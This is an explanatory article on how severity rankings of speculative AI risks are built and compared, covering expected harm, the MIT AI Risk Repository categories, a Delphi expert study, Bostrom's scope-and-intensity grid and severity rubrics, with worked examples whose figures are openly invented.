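# How the severity of speculative AI risks is ranked and compared

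## What a severity ranking measures

A severity ranking of AI risks is an ordered list of harms that artificial intelligence might cause, often running from nuisances such as spam up to human extinction. Journalists publish such lists, researchers compile them from surveys of experts, lawmakers sort uses of AI into tiers, and AI companies define levels of danger in their safety policies. The lists look alike but often measure different things, so two lists based on the same beliefs about the world can put different harms at the top, such as extinction in one and online fraud in the other.

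### Risk, severity and likelihood

Part of the trouble is that "risk" has several meanings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It can mean an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, or a cause of one, such as smoking. It can also mean a probability, as when someone puts the risk that smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life at about 50%. Lists of AI dangers can easily mix causes, such as deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people), with events, such as mass unemployment. For ranking, it helps to use "risk" only to mean a possible harm, described by how likely it is, how bad it would be and over what period.

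Official definitions of risk cover both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). Neither definition specifies how to combine the two. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, where the first two together stand roughly for likelihood.

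Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. A strict severity ranking therefore excludes probability, though many lists called severity rankings are partly based on it.

Likelihood is the probability that an outcome happens within a stated period, called the time horizon. The number means little without that period. Engineers generally state probabilities per unit of time, such as per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, independent of earlier years, its chance of happening at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, in ten years and about 63% in a century. Two experts could therefore give 1% and 63% for the same disaster and still agree, if one means per year and the other per century.

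A severity ranking also needs a unit. Deaths are a common choice because people can count them, but they leave out many other harms. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also covers serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't specify how many breaches of rights equal one death, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide that.

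When nobody can quantify the damage, rankers usually use levels such as minor, moderate, severe and catastrophic. These levels form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Numbering them 1 to 4 does not make a 4 twice as bad as a 2. If a 2 stands for ten deaths and a 4 for a million, the 4 is a hundred thousand times as bad. Paté-Cornell (2025) makes a similar point about qualitative risk assessments in general, whose results are adjectives or statements that one risk is bigger than another.

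With real numbers for both probability and damage, a ranker can calculate expected harm: the sum, over all outcomes, of probability times amount of harm. If a risk has outcomes 1 to n, with probabilities p and harms x, then

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

"Expected" is a technical word here. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths, although the actual toll will be either a million or zero. A certain loss of 1,000 lives has the same expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk by this formula for that reason. They preferred to describe a risk by its full list of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence, and they warned that reducing the list to one number loses a great deal of information. They were right about the loss, but a ranking needs one position per item,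 so every ranker has to discard some of that information.

### Catastrophic, existential and speculative risks

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide. The term has no agreed lower limit. *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter in a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives a rough threshold of 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today. The Black Death just meets that threshold, but the 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 3 to 6% of humanity, does not.

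An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Terminal harm includes death and any irreversible crippling of the life the victims could have led, so a worldwide tyranny that could never end would count even if it killed few people. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could recover, a distinction that a count of deaths would miss. The exact definition is still disputed. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things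 whether it should refer to lost potential or lost expected value.

Both terms describe severity, not probability, so a risk can be existential at one chance in ten or one in ten billion. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom holds that a risk depends on what people know when they have to decide.

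The bomb test was also a speculative risk, meaning one with few or no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of belief. To define probability precisely, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is exactly as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. This method lets people put a number on something that has never happened, but it gives them no evidence for that number.

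Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic risks from AI, so experts often give their best guesses. The summary on the website of CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Lohn's brief, compares this to rolling a die after seeing only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Depending on the hidden sides, the chance of rolling a star is anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and reasoning about dice can't narrow that range.

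A risk can be more or less speculative, and calling it speculative doesn't mean it is far-fetched or severe. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, for example. Bengio and colleagues treat such harms as well documented, but add that there is still little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

### Three orders from the same numbers

People who say that one AI risk is "worse" than another may mean that its worst possible outcome is worse, that they worry about it more, or that its expected harm is greater. The example below compares three risks over the next ten years, using figures made up to show how the ranking can change with the meaning. The figures are not estimates of the real dangers.

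The first risk is faulty AI software that guides treatment in hospitals. The second is an AI-aided cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity in winter. The third is a virus that someone designs with AI help and releases. Each risk has a milder outcome and a worst outcome. At most one of the two can happen, and if neither does, nobody dies. Concern is the median answer in an imaginary public survey, on a scale from 1 (not worried) to 5 (extremely worried).

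| Risk | Milder outcome | Worst outcome | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | 50% chance of 10,000 deaths | 10% chance of 100,000 deaths | 2 |
| Grid attack | 10% chance of 2,000 deaths | 1% chance of 500,000 deaths | 5 |
| Designed virus | 0.1% chance of 1 million deaths | 0.001% chance of 100 million deaths | 4 |

The expected harms, in deaths over ten years, are:

- Hospital software: (0.5 × 10,000) + (0.1 × 100,000) = 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000
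- Grid attack: (0.1 × 2,000) + (0.01 × 500,000) = 200 + 5,000 = 5,200
- Designed virus: (0.001 × 1,000,000) + (0.00001 × 100,000,000) = 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000

The table, which nobody in the example disputes, supports three different rankings. The virus has the worst possible outcome, followed by the grid attack and then the hospital software. Ranking by expected harm reverses that order. People are most concerned about the grid attack, then the virus, then the hospital software, perhaps because most people have been through a power cut and can imagine a longer one. The virus and the grid attack therefore both rank above the hospital software in two of the three rankings, even though the hospital software has by far the largest expected death toll.

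The order by expected harm is fragile, however, because first place depends on the probability of the worst virus, the number with the least evidence behind it. Raising that probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000 brings the virus's expected harm to 1,000 + 20,000 = 21,000 deaths and moves it from last place to first. It overtakes the hospital software at about 1 in 7,100. Even at the higher probability, such a virus would appear about once in 50,000 years, so nobody could use historical records to distinguish between the two estimates.

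Ranking risks by their worst outcome still depends on judgements of likelihood, even though it uses no explicit probabilities. With enough imagination, someone can construct a story in which almost any risk ends in extinction. For example, a blackout could disable a warning system, a government could mistake the failure for an attack, and a nuclear war could follow. If every risk has extinction as its worst outcome, the ranking can't distinguish between them. The ranker therefore has to exclude the stories that seem too improbable, usually without stating that judgement.

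### The steps in making a ranking

Every ranking involves four steps, whether or not its makers write them down: choosing the items, grading the outcomes, assigning probabilities, and combining the results into an order. Formal risk management uses much the same steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has chapters on identifying risks, analysing their severity and likelihood, and evaluating them, in that order.

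The choice of which risks to rank reflects a view of the technology. The Federation of American Scientists describes one camp that thinks AI is overhyped, and so looks at fraud and misallocated capital, and another that expects increasingly autonomous systems, and so looks at loss of control. Each camp could draw up a careful ranking that leaves out the other's main worry. Both rankings will also miss some harms, because, as *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out, many potential harms from the most advanced AI have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined. For unknown scenarios in general, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category and giving it a probability like any other item, but a ranker would still have to judge how severe the harms in that category would be.

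Grading the outcomes means choosing a unit and, often, a scale. The example counted deaths, and if it had counted money, the grid attack might well have come first. The probabilities may come from counted cases, from a model of how the harm would come about, or from judgement, as in a 2025 Delphi study of AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. An analyst can combine the grades and probabilities by multiplying and adding, as above, by reading a priority off a grid of likelihood against severity, or by deciding what feels worse. In a survey of concern, the respondents do all of these steps themselves. They may be thinking of different outcomes over different periods, and the analyst sees only their final answers.

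### What people use rankings for

The right ranking depends on its purpose. A public information office deciding which fears to address needs risks ranked by how much they concern people, even if that is a poor guide to the danger. An emergency planner deciding how many hospital beds to hold in reserve needs the worst possible outcomes listed first, perhaps leaving out the very improbable ones.

Regulators often don't need a full ranking of risks. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, describes the principle behind the AI Act on its *Risk levels* page as "the higher the risk posed by an AI application, the stricter the regulation". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* summarises the law's four tiers as prohibited, tightly regulated, subject to transparency obligations, and largely unregulated. Whether a use of AI is the fifth or the sixth most dangerous matters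 only if a boundary between tiers separates the two positions.

Setting a budget requires yet another ranking, because money should go where it reduces harm the most, which may not be where the harm is greatest. Bostrom made a similar point: other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can change its probability significantly. Kaplan and Garrick would have the decision-maker ask what else the same money could buy. Suppose a fixed sum, spent on any one of the three invented risks, would cut expected deaths by 5% for hospital software, 10% for grid attacks and 50% for designed viruses. It would save an expected 750, 520 or 1,000 lives, respectively. The money should go to reducing the virus risk, even though its expected harm is the smallest of the three.

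## Choosing and grouping the risks to be ranked

Anyone ranking risks first has to choose which ones to include and how to divide them into categories. Both choices affect the final order. For example, a broad category tends to rank above a narrow one simply because it covers more ways for things to go wrong.

### From 1,725 entries to 24 categories

A widely cited list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. They compiled it from lists of dangers that other people had published. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that found 17,288 documents. Software predicted which ones were relevant, and the team stopped screening after 7,945, when they were unlikely to find more. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 31, bringing the total to 74. Altogether,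 40 of the 74 came from recommendations, so the contents depend partly on who was in touch with the team.

The team left out documents that were not in English, that covered a single industry, or that dealt with only one category of risk. These rules are sensible for a study of general lists, but they can exclude a danger that is covered only in specialist literature.

The team copied 1,725 entries from the 74 documents, but the number of distinct risks is smaller because some entries overlap. If a document has a heading on privacy and a subheading on leaks of personal data, both count, and so do near-identical entries from different documents.

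To group the entries, the team started with a 2022 list of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six broad areas. They tried to sort 100 entries into its categories, changed the categories where entries didn't fit, and repeated the process. Many of the entries that didn't fit concerned technical failures of AI systems, so the team added a seventh area for them. They ended with 24 categories and could sort 1,506 entries into them. The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

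Two changes to the list matter for ranking. The second draft had a separate category for lethal autonomous weapons, but the final list groups them with cyberattacks and all other weapons. The team also split the category for misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's) because it mixed what systems do with what they are able to do. The abilities became a new category, "dangerous capabilities". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) later used the 24 categories in a Delphi study of 272 experts. The new category and the enlarged weapons category were two of the three that tied for the highest average severity.

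The table gives the percentage of source documents that mention each category, as of the March 2026 version. The categories run down the left half and then down the right.

| Category | Documents | Category | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | Loss of human agency | 34% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | Toxic content | 33% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% |
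| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Devaluation of human effort | 32% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | Lack of transparency | 30% |
| Misalignment | 49% | Governance failure | 27% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | Dangerous capabilities | 26% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | Competitive dynamics | 21% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
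| False or misleading information | 37% | Loss of consensus reality | 16% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 37% | Risks from interacting AI systems | 7% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 34% | AI welfare and rights | 3% |

Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or how severe the risks are, so the table is not a severity ranking. Dangerous capabilities come 19th in it and competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) 20th, yet in the Delphi study both tie for first with a third risk, weapons and cyberattacks. The documents are also not independent, because three of them are by Weidinger and colleagues and list much the same risks.

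The counts are better evidence of how incomplete most lists are. The broadest document covers 20 of the 24 categories, but the average one covers 8, so someone who borrowed a typical list would start with two-thirds of the categories missing.

### How splitting a category changes its rank

The experts in the Delphi study gave "weapons and cyberattacks" an average probability of 21.0% of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. They gave "false information" 12.8%. Suppose the survey had instead listed weapons and cyberattacks as two categories, each equally likely to cause a catastrophe and independent of the other. Call the probability for each half q. The probability that neither half causes a catastrophe is then (1 − q)², which has to equal 1 − 0.21, or 0.79:

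(1 − q)² = 0.79

1 − q = √0.79 ≈ 0.889

q ≈ 0.111

Each half gets about 11.1% and ranks below false information, even though nobody has changed their mind. Three equal parts would get 7.6% each, and four would get 5.7%.

The result assumes that the two halves are independent and equal. If they are independent but unequal, both fall below false information's 12.8% only if the smaller half is at least 9.4%. A split of 18% and 3.7% would put one half well above false information.

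Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If two halves each have probability q of a catastrophe, the probability of at least one is 2q minus the probability of both. Each half would match or exceed false information's 12.8% if the probability of both were at least 4.6%, since 2 × 12.8% − 4.6% = 21.0%. At 4.6%, given a catastrophe in one half, the other would have about a 36% chance of one. This is a strong link, but it is possible if both dangers depend mainly on how capable AI becomes in the next five years.

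Because 21.0% is an average, the result also depends on how much the experts disagreed. If half the experts had said 2% and the other half 40%, and each had split their own figure in the same way, the average for each half of the risk would be 11.8% rather than 11.1%. More extreme disagreement would raise it further.

Merging categories has the opposite effect. If "false information" were merged with an independent category that had a 10% probability of catastrophe, the combined probability would be 1 − (0.872 × 0.90), or 21.5%, just above the figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

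Grouping can also decide which risk comes first in a vote. The Delphi experts each chose the three categories that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while 22.1% chose "disinformation and influence" and 21.6% chose "loss of consensus reality", where people no longer agree on basic facts. These last two are similar enough that another researcher might have merged them. If everyone who chose either one had chosen the merged category, it would have come first unless about 17% or more of all the experts had chosen both.

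Ranking by expected harm has the same weakness, because splitting a category divides its expected harm among the parts. The total stays the same, so a budget for all the parts together need not change. Ranking by worst outcome is less sensitive to splitting, because at least one part keeps the worst outcome of the whole category.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their weapons category is broad, ranging from national autonomous-weapons programmes to individuals misusing off-the-shelf tools. They kept it whole because a finer division would have given the experts too much work. The experts already had to rate severity under two scenarios, as well as the vulnerability and responsibility of different groups.

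### Overlapping categories, and causes mixed with harms

If someone uses an AI system to make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under "weapons and cyberattacks" or under "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or an accident. They concede that the two categories overlap in practice and that help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

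Slattery and colleagues filed each database entry under its single most relevant category, so overlap between categories does not lead to double counting. When experts estimate probabilities, however, the same imagined attack can raise their answers for two categories. Dangerous capabilities received 21.5% and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, so two of the top places may largely reflect the same concern. The probability of a catastrophe in at least one of these categories could be as low as 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe also counts as a capabilities catastrophe, or as high as 42.5%, if they never coincide.

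"Competitive dynamics" poses a different problem because it is a cause of other risks on the list. It is defined as developers and states racing for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. If the race leads a company to release a system that criminals use to shut down hospitals, the deaths come from the cyberattack, and the race is one of its causes. Ranking the two against each other is like ranking smoking against lung cancer. "Governance failure" and "lack of transparency" are largely causes too.

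Such causes belong in risk management because governments can act on them, but they should be measured by how much removing them would lower the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack is 10% with a race between developers and 6% without one. An expert who counts every catastrophe in which the race plays a part might rate the race at 10%, but ending it would lower the probability by only 4 percentage points. The smaller number is the one to use when comparing the race with other things a government could change. Experts who are asked only how likely a category is to cause catastrophe could give either number.

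### Lists by cause and lists by outcome

Slattery and colleagues found that some of their source documents sort risks by how they arise and others by the harm that results, and they could not fit the two kinds into one scheme. A 2016 list by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts dangerous AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after release, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through their environment or through their own development. That gives eight routes to danger, none of which specifies what the danger is. Weidinger's list sorts risks by harm, under headings such as misinformation and discrimination.

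The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) includes a more recent list of the first kind, in which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI sort risks into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. An engineered epidemic could fall under misuse if terrorists started it, loss of control if an AI system started it against its makers' wishes, or accident if a virus escaped from a laboratory. A list by outcome would put all three in one category.

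The two kinds of list can be hard to combine, even when both use the same estimates. The invented figures below are expected deaths, in thousands.

| Cause | Epidemic | Power failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Misalignment | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Accident | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 22 |

Readers can't tell from the two lists alone which combination of cause and outcome is the greatest danger. Although misuse is the worst cause and epidemics are the worst outcome, epidemics caused by misuse account for just 3 of the 22 deaths. Power failures caused by misuse account for more than twice as many.

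Grouping risks by cause suits people who design safeguards, because stopping a terrorist and correcting a misaligned AI system take different measures. A hospital planner needs the risks grouped by outcome, because patients need the same beds whether a terrorist or an AI system released the virus.

Slattery and colleagues classified each risk by both category and cause. For cause, they recorded whether people or AI systems are responsible, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after release. Assigning a cause can be awkward. The source documents attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people, but the rest have an unclear cause or arise from the two together. The team accepts that people and AI systems jointly cause many real risks.

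### What lists tend to leave out

A list of separate items works best for harms that happen at a definite moment and have one main cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk ends in an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken societies until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most lists would include each of these smaller harms separately, with a moderate grade, but leave out the collapse, which might be worse than anything listed.

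*Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, ordinary people have power today partly because economies, states and cultures need their labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaces people in these roles, these checks may weaken without anyone seizing power. The 24 categories include parts of this process under loss of human agency, power centralisation, and inequality and worse jobs. Dividing it among three categories can lower its rank in the same way as splitting weapons from cyberattacks. A newer document in the Repository avoids this by listing gradual loss of control as its own risk, alongside sudden loss of control.

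The Delphi study's five-year horizon adds to the difficulty because it is too short for a process that takes decades. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts found it easier to imagine security disasters reaching the catastrophic level than slow social and economic change doing so, which could have biased the severity ratings.

Interactions between risks usually have no row either. Suppose that an epidemic and a breakdown of public trust are independent and each have a 10% probability. If both happen, the public ignores health advice and an extra million people die. The probability of both is 1%, so the combination adds 10,000 expected deaths. A ranker who assesses each risk on its own will miss these deaths, and one who includes them in both rows will count them twice. The Repository does not record interactions of this sort. Its category for interacting AI systems is narrower, covering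 cases such as trading programs that learn to collude, and only 7% of the source documents mention it.

Laws and policies have some of the same gaps. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), produced with CSET, compares more than 1,000 governance documents with several sets of categories, including AI risks. It reports weaker coverage of power centralisation, the devaluation of human work, interacting AI systems and AI welfare. One explanation it offers is that some risks fit existing legal concepts better than others. Privacy and security, for instance, were regulatory concerns long before these documents appeared.

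AI welfare risk is the possible harm to AI systems themselves, if some of them can suffer or have interests that matter morally. Only two of the Repository's source documents discuss it. The Delphi study included it, but Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures because the survey couldn't measure it properly. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of them to AI systems, so experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and when asked who was responsible for the risk, they disagreed about whether it meant harm to AI systems or to people.

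The authors warn against reading the low ratings as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant. They are right, but the warning is hard to reconcile with their headline claim that all 24 risks, including AI welfare, have more than a 5% probability of catastrophe. The claim is safer for the other 23. Adding a risk to the list is of little use if the severity scale doesn't count harm to those it affects. The authors add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

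Some very bad futures that fall short of extinction, such as the permanent tyranny that Bostrom's definition covers, are also hard to find on these lists. Slattery and colleagues mention a totalitarian regime that would be very hard to remove, but they place it under "power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits", so a single grade has to cover both permanent dictatorship and unequal access to AI products. A future in which vast numbers of animals or AI systems suffer has no category of its own.

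### The case for short lists

Adding rows to cover all these omissions would make the risks harder to rank, because the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the list. Four items make 6 pairs, 24 make 276, and 1,725 make 1,486,950. Nobody can carefully compare that many pairs, so a very long list would need a mechanical scoring rule, which brings its own assumptions.

Longer lists also leave fewer qualified experts to rate each risk. In the Delphi study, experts rated the severity of only the categories they knew about, and the number of experts per category ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Dividing environmental harm into water use, carbon emissions and mining would leave some parts with very few qualified experts, and each average would depend heavily on who happened to take part.

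A short list can be enough when the same people would take the same action on everything in a category. If one agency screens all orders for synthetic DNA, it may gain little from separate ranks for terrorists and reckless hobbyists. Combining cyberattacks with autonomous weapons makes less sense, because software security does little to limit weapons that armies buy.

Researchers can also start with broad categories and divide only the most serious ones, as Saeri and colleagues suggest for future work. This could miss a serious risk if categories are ranked by average severity, because many mild harms can lower the rating of a category that also contains a very serious one. If experts instead estimate the probability of at least one catastrophe, and do so consistently, a broad category can never score lower than its most dangerous part.

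## Scales that grade outcomes from minor to existential

An AI-run cyberattack that kills 60 people is bad enough to count as catastrophic under California's AI safety law, but in the Delphi study it would be only "substantial", the middle of five levels. A word such as "severe" is imprecise by itself, because one person may use it for ten deaths and another for ten million. Its meaning on a scale depends on its anchor, the concrete description or number that defines the level.

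### Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity

The grid that Bostrom used in 2002 to define existential risk has no numbers, only an example for each box.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Probability plays no part in the boxes. Bostrom treats it as a third dimension that a ranker can add afterwards.

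The grid ranks only some pairs of harms. One harm clearly outranks another if it is higher on one axis and at least as high on the other. This rule settles 12 of the 15 possible comparisons between boxes. The three it leaves open are a fatal car crash against a recession, a fatal car crash against a thinner ozone layer, and genocide against a thinner ozone layer. In each of these, one harm reaches more people and the other does more to each person. Most people would call genocide worse than a thinner ozone layer, but that judgment requires weighing the number of people affected against the intensity of the harm, and the grid doesn't include a way to do that.

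A risk's category also depends on whose losses the ranker counts. Bostrom's example of a ten-year Nazi-style empire would be endurable for humanity as a whole but terminal for the groups it persecutes. Similarly, he classes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as less than existential, though it could be terminal for the cities involved.

All outcomes graded existential have the same grade, so any order among them must be based on something else. Bostrom lists sudden extinctions roughly from most to least probable, starting with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. Every item on the list ends in extinction, so the order does not rank them by severity.

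In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom enlarged the grid to fifteen boxes, with three levels of severity (imperceptible, endurable and crushing) and five of scope. He added two levels of scope, "trans-generational" for harms that last many generations and "pan-generational" for those that affect nearly all future generations. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. The extra levels separate a disaster that ruins the lives of everyone now alive from one that also ruins the lives of their descendants.

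*A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticises an intermediate version of the grid, by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, for mixing space and time on its scope axis. Personal, local and global describe how far a harm spreads, while trans-generational describes how long it lasts. Nuclear waste that poisons one valley for 10,000 years is therefore both local and trans-generational. Separate axes for space and time would solve this, but they would also leave more pairs of harms with no clear order.

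### Six colours for the chance of extinction

Another approach is to fix the outcome and grade how likely it is. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) proposed a six-colour scale based mainly on the probability of human extinction in the next 100 years. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how worried to be about an asteroid. Each colour has a level of response, taken from work by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

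| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
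| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing and strict government controls | Loss of control over AI |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy on an extreme war footing | A larger Cuban missile crisis |

Turchin and Denkenberger chose extinction as the reference point because it is easier to define than lost potential, which Bostrom uses. As a result, a permanent worldwide tyranny has no obvious colour on their scale unless it also makes extinction more likely.

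Most of the bands span a factor of 100, because the authors think that experts can estimate such probabilities only to about the nearest power of ten. They add that the exact figure rarely affects what people should do. They argue that an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth calls for nearly the same action as one with a 25% chance. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with their own table. If the impact would cause extinction, 5% is orange and 25% is red, and the two colours call for very different responses.

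To bring in smaller disasters, Turchin and Denkenberger estimate how often these would lead to extinction. They suggest at least a 1% chance for a global catastrophe, which they define as more than a billion deaths, and 10% for a collapse of civilisation. These factors roughly reproduce their colours:

- They put the chance of a collapse through nuclear war at around 10% this century. Multiplied by 10%, this gives a 1% chance of extinction, which is orange.
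- They give a sudden 10% fall in the world's food production, which could kill a tenth of humanity, a chance of about 1% a year. That is about 63% over a century. Multiplied by 1%, it gives 0.6%, also orange.
- They put the chance that global warming kills a billion people at around 1%. Multiplied by 1%, this gives 0.01%, which is yellow.

The result depends heavily on the two factors, both of which are guesses. The method also counts a billion deaths only for their chance of leading to extinction.

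A risk may also move up one colour if it needs action within about five years, but purple is only for emergencies. Scientists may adjust a colour for how preventable a risk is or how strongly it affects other risks. Turchin and Denkenberger deliberately left the details to be worked out in use. They allow a risk to be given a colour even when nobody can estimate its probability, and give AI as the example.

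This flexibility makes the red grade for AI hard to interpret. A more detailed version of the scale puts the chance that misaligned AI destroys all life on Earth at between 1% and 10%. For human extinction, that range would be orange. AI may be graded higher because losing all life is worse than losing humanity, but the scale has no rule for how many colours a worse outcome adds. The scale may still suit its stated purpose of starting a conversation with the public and policymakers. Someone comparing severities would need the probability, the outcome and the adjustments separately.

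### The five levels of the Delphi study

For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues needed a scale for harms as different as deaths, lost money and rigged elections, and they adapted one from two earlier works. One was CSET's AI Harm Framework, which Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). The framework separates tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm, such as a loss of privacy. The other was Simon Mylius's *Harm Severity Scales* (2024).

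The resulting rubric has five levels and ten columns, one for each area of harm. Four of the columns appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained leak of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
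| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

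The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, and human and civil rights.

Many events cause several kinds of harm. For these, experts were to use the highest level that applied, according to the results website made by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. Suppose criminals use AI to attack a group of hospitals. One patient dies, the hospitals lose $50 million, and the attackers steal the records of 2 million people. The death and the financial loss are both level 3, but the stolen records are level 4, so the whole attack is level 4. Under this rule, if one type of harm has low thresholds, it can raise the grade of every event that involves it.

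### Testing the anchors

#### Deaths and money

The "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion. US agencies value a prevented death at around $10 million, or somewhat more, when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million each, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the level's financial threshold. At the same rate, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, which is well within level 4.

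The rubric equates deaths with dollars at inconsistent rates, which is a problem even for someone who rejects putting a price on lives. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. Level 5 starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per death. To keep the earlier rate, its dollar threshold would have to be $1 trillion.

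This favours risks that mainly cost money, because they can reach the top level with much less harm. It might help explain why the experts, surprisingly, thought environmental harm about as likely as dangerous capabilities to be catastrophic within five years, assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. The environmental category includes data centres' energy use and the materials in AI hardware. It is easier to see how these could do $100 billion of damage by 2030 than how they could kill a million people. But the published averages don't show whether the experts had financial damage or deaths in mind, and the environmental column defines level 5 separately, as devastation on the scale of a continent.

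#### Stolen data and power cuts

Level 4 covers both privacy breaches affecting more than a million people and events that cause up to a million deaths. Taken literally, this makes a leak of 1.1 million customers' addresses as severe as an epidemic that kills 900,000 people. Breaches of that size are common, so an expert who applied the definition strictly would have to treat level 4 harm to privacy as almost certain.

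The top level of the infrastructure column has a similar problem. The rubric describes Level 5 as a continental or global collapse, but its example is several countries without power. The April 2025 blackout, which cut power to most of Spain and Portugal for much of a day and killed few people, fits the example but not the description. The rubric sets no minimum duration that would rule it out.

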